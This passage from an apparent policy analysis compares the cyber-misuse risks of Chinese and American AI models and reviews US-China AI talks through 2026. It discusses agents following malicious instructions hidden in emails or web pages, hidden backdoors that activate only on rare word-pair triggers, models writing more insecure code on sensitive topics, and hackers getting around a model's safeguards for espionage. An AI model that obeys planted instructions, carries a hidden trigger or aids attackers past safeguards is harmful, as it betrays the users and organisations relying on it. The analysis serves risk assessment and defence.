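Remler claims this bias grows with each new model, but the evidence for a general trend is thin. The clearest support comes from two versions of DeepSeek-R1 released four months apart, whose scores in Chinese rose from 9.3% to 25.7%. The Kimi and Qwen models, however, came out later and scored no higher.

Political bias in a model can do real harm if millions of people rely on that model for information. But it makes little difference to misuse, because a criminal who wants a software exploit doesn't need accurate answers to political questions.

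The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This is a relative increase, so if R1 normally wrote such flaws into 20% of its programs, the rate would rise to as much as 30%. Nobody has established that DeepSeek intended this, and it could be a side effect of training the model to avoid certain subjects.

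#### Where the data goes

When people use a model through a Chinese company's own service, their data passes through Chinese infrastructure, and the authorities can demand it. Running the weights elsewhere, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, removes this risk. Remler concedes that a locally hosted model doesn't send data to China but argues that other problems remain, such as political bias and a tendency to obey instructions from strangers.

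An AI agent has a serious weakness if it follows malicious instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or a web page. CAISI found in 2025 that agents running on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on American models. In another test, such attacks succeeded 77% of the time against DeepSeek's R1 and 27% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview, a ratio of about three. The size of the difference depends heavily on the test, and both results are for older models.

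This weakness matters to the first step of the argument because it affects the target's defenses. A company whose agents follow strangers' instructions is easier to attack, whichever model the attacker uses. The cause is probably poor security training, and developers in either country could improve that training or neglect it.

#### Backdoors

The hardest possibility to rule out is a backdoor, which is behavior someone has deliberately hidden in a model so that it appears only under certain conditions. Suppose a model writes insecure code only when two particular words appear next to each other. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion possible pairs, so a tester who tried a million of them would have a 0.04% chance of finding the right one.

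Remler's evidence that Chinese models might contain backdoors is indirect. Researchers have demonstrated the technique, Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services, and American and allied authorities have reported backdoors in equipment from Huawei. Tests that would miss a backdoor in a Chinese model would also miss one in an American model. The two countries' models differ in which government could order a backdoor and whether the company could refuse.

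A possible backdoor is a good reason for a power company or a defense contractor to care where its models come from. But an attacker who downloads a model to write exploits has little to fear from a backdoor meant for someone else.

### Private attackers and governments

A private attacker gets the same models as everyone else. A government can get more from companies in its own country, including private weights, unreleased models, versions without safeguards and help from their engineers. The Chinese and US governments therefore never have quite equal access to both countries' models.

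China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political freedom to refuse. Procurement records show that the Chinese military has adopted models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that some units use them for intelligence work. Seventy percent of the entities that won AI-related military contracts in 2023 and 2024 were nontraditional suppliers that didn't report state ownership.

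A 2021 rule may matter even more for hacking. It requires Chinese companies to report software vulnerabilities to the government before disclosing them publicly. If Z.ai followed the rule for the flaws GLM-5.3 found in widely used software, Chinese officials may have had a list of them before many maintainers could fix them. An outsider with the same model would have had to find the flaws again. The developer's country could therefore have given one government an advantage unrelated to the model's ability or openness.

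American companies also serve their government. Claude reportedly helped the US military choose targets in Iran in 2026, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack. To people in Tehran, American models look more dangerous than Chinese ones. Remler responds that American developers publish more about their models and operate under the rule of law, while Chinese companies can't appeal government demands to an independent court. This difference is real, although the Mythos order showed how quickly the US government can also force a company to comply.

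States use foreign models too. The hackers whom Anthropic linked to China used Claude for espionage, and OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. In both cases, an American company could see the activity. According to leaked documents, the Beijing company GoLaxy built a similar influence system on DeepSeek, which no American developer could monitor or shut down. Spies may find a foreign closed model useful for a while, but they can rely much more on a domestic or downloaded one.

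### Which factor best tracks risk?

In December, AISI tested a Chinese and an American model against the same simulated networks, with no working safeguards on either. This was close to the experiment described in the third step. The table adds three real cases.

| Case | Developer's country | Access | Safeguards | User | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's test | United States | Closed | Switched off | Testers | Completed 2 of 10 attacks on Doing Life |
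| Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's test | China | Open | No refusals | Testers | Completed 3 of 10 attacks on Doing Life |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | United States | Closed | On, but the hackers got around them | Suspected Chinese state group | A handful of break-ins before Anthropic caught the group |
| Hugging Face breach | United States | Closed | Switched off | OpenAI, for a test | An accidental break-in |
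| Hugging Face investigation | China | Open | No refusals reported | The victim | Analysis of the attack |

The developer's country was a poor predictor of what happened in these cases. Two models of similar ability from different countries did about equally well in AISI's test, although with only ten runs each, the test could have missed a sizable difference. In the Hugging Face cases, American models caused the damage and a Chinese model helped investigate it.

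Capability matters most, because a model that can't break into a network doesn't threaten it, however open the model is. Among models capable enough to be a threat, openness doesn't predict the known incidents very well. Most of the attacks companies have described in detail involved closed American models, partly because the developers of those models can see misuse. Semafor also cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, most of it closed, to plan attacks.

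Openness makes a bigger difference to what anyone can do about misuse. Anthropic could detect the espionage campaign and learn from it, but nobody could do the same for a hacker running Kimi K3.1 Pro on private servers. The most useful warning sign for private misuse is therefore a dangerously capable model that is available without enforceable safeguards. For state use, it is the strength of the best model a government can get from its own companies, whether or not the public has seen it. Five cases are too few to rank the factors statistically, but the difference between private and state use also follows from which models each group can obtain.

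### Testing

Remler makes six recommendations:

- The Commerce Department should publish a risk assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release.
- The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, should issue alerts about Chinese models and set up a center where AI companies share information about threats.
- Commerce should write security-testing guidelines for cloud companies that host models from untrusted foreign developers.
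- The Energy Department should run classified tests of Chinese models.
- The State Department should meet monthly with a core group of allies about Chinese AI.
- Commerce should report on China's AI industry twice a year.

The first three would be just as useful for other strong open-weight models, such as Amazon's Ergo or Mistral Large 4. Testers with a limited budget can still reasonably start with Chinese models, because these are currently the strongest that anyone can download. Remler proposes giving CAISI $10–20 million a year for the work, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

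The main benefit would be speed. An assessment within 72 hours of the hosted launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have come out nine days before anyone could download the model. AISI published its results 34 days after the download became available. CAISI's verdict on GLM-5.3 also came 34 days after Z.ai announced the model. A three-day test would be less thorough than AISI's and couldn't stop a release, but defenders would know sooner what to expect.

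### Release standards and the value of a lead

A common standard for publishing weights is harder to achieve than testing, because the protection depends on whoever publishes first. If T is the date when a dangerous ability becomes available without enforceable safeguards, then

T = min(T_US, T_China, T_others)

Suppose an American company is due to publish a model with a dangerous capability in June 2027, and a Chinese company is due to publish an equally capable one in April. Either company could delay publication until September.

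| Who waits? | American release | Chinese release | Available to everyone from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | June | April | April |
| Only the American company | September | April | April |
| Only the Chinese company | June | September | June |
| Both | September | September | September |

If only the American company waited, defenders would gain no extra time and the company would lose customers in the meantime. If only the Chinese company waited, defenders would gain two months, but its American rival would then publish first. Defenders get the full five months only if both companies wait, and a French developer could still undo that by publishing sooner.

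The two governments would also have to agree on what the standard covers. China's official safety framework lists "challenges to existing social order" among the risks of AI, and Americans would call efforts to prevent such challenges censorship. A standard that measured only models' abilities in hacking and biological weapons would avoid most of that dispute.

American officials put more weight on staying ahead. Bessent described the US lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead helps the American military, and it gives defenders time if they have access to the better model. But Remler, who also wants to slow Chinese developers down, warns against relying on rankings, because a Chinese model that can run a cyber campaign by itself is a threat "regardless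 of whether an American system is better". The report predicted that Chinese models would reach that point in 2026. This was roughly right, since by October Kimi K3.1 Pro could sometimes break into a small simulated company network unaided.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have agreed on AI before. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, under President Trump, the two sides decided to start new talks.

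China and the US held their first round of dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Bessent used the trip to propose a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, with chip controls kept out of the discussion. Days later, Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. In announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments promised another exchange in November.

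On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release, according to the Reuters story *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks when he met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterward that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. It is unclear whether the promised November exchange was a separate meeting or part of the summit.

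By December 2026, the US and China had a dialogue, an agreement in principle on military decisions and a plan for an alert channel, but no common release standard. Public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Hugging Face breach suggests what such a channel could achieve. OpenAI linked the breach to its models a week after the attack ended. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington could have told Beijing then. That would still have been valuable, because the company might otherwise have blamed the US government. But the channel would be nearly useless for misuse of downloaded weights, because the developer wouldn't know about an attack either.

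### Why the rivals might not cooperate

Both governments want to keep criminals from using AI to attack their hospitals and banks. China already faces this threat, since students in Changsha have used Claude against Chinese organizations. Cooperation is still difficult for several reasons.

The same information that makes a model safer can help a rival. A set of hacking tasks with an automatic grader is a good test, but a developer can also use it to train a better hacking model, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.3. Sharing test results is also awkward because it reveals what each side's best models can do. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials see this as an advantage of the talks, which they say give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, which gives them a reason to reveal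 little.

Neither side trusts the other's motives. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). Remler calls Americans who favor cooperation with Beijing "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses AI safety to extend its power. Neither government can easily check which unreleased models the other's companies have, so each has to worry that the other would use a pause to catch up or pull ahead.

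The American position also contains a tension between competition and cooperation. When Trump agreed to the alert channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. In Shenzhen, he opposed global AI rules on the same day that Xi asked for coordination (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). His administration had announced its new limits on Chinese access to chips three days earlier. The two countries can compete over chips and still cooperate on incidents, as the United States and the Soviet Union shared a hotline while competing over nuclear weapons, but each new restriction gives Beijing another reason to hold back.

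The AI talks also depend on trade relations because they began as part of the trade negotiations. The current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will probably have to decide whether to extend the truce.
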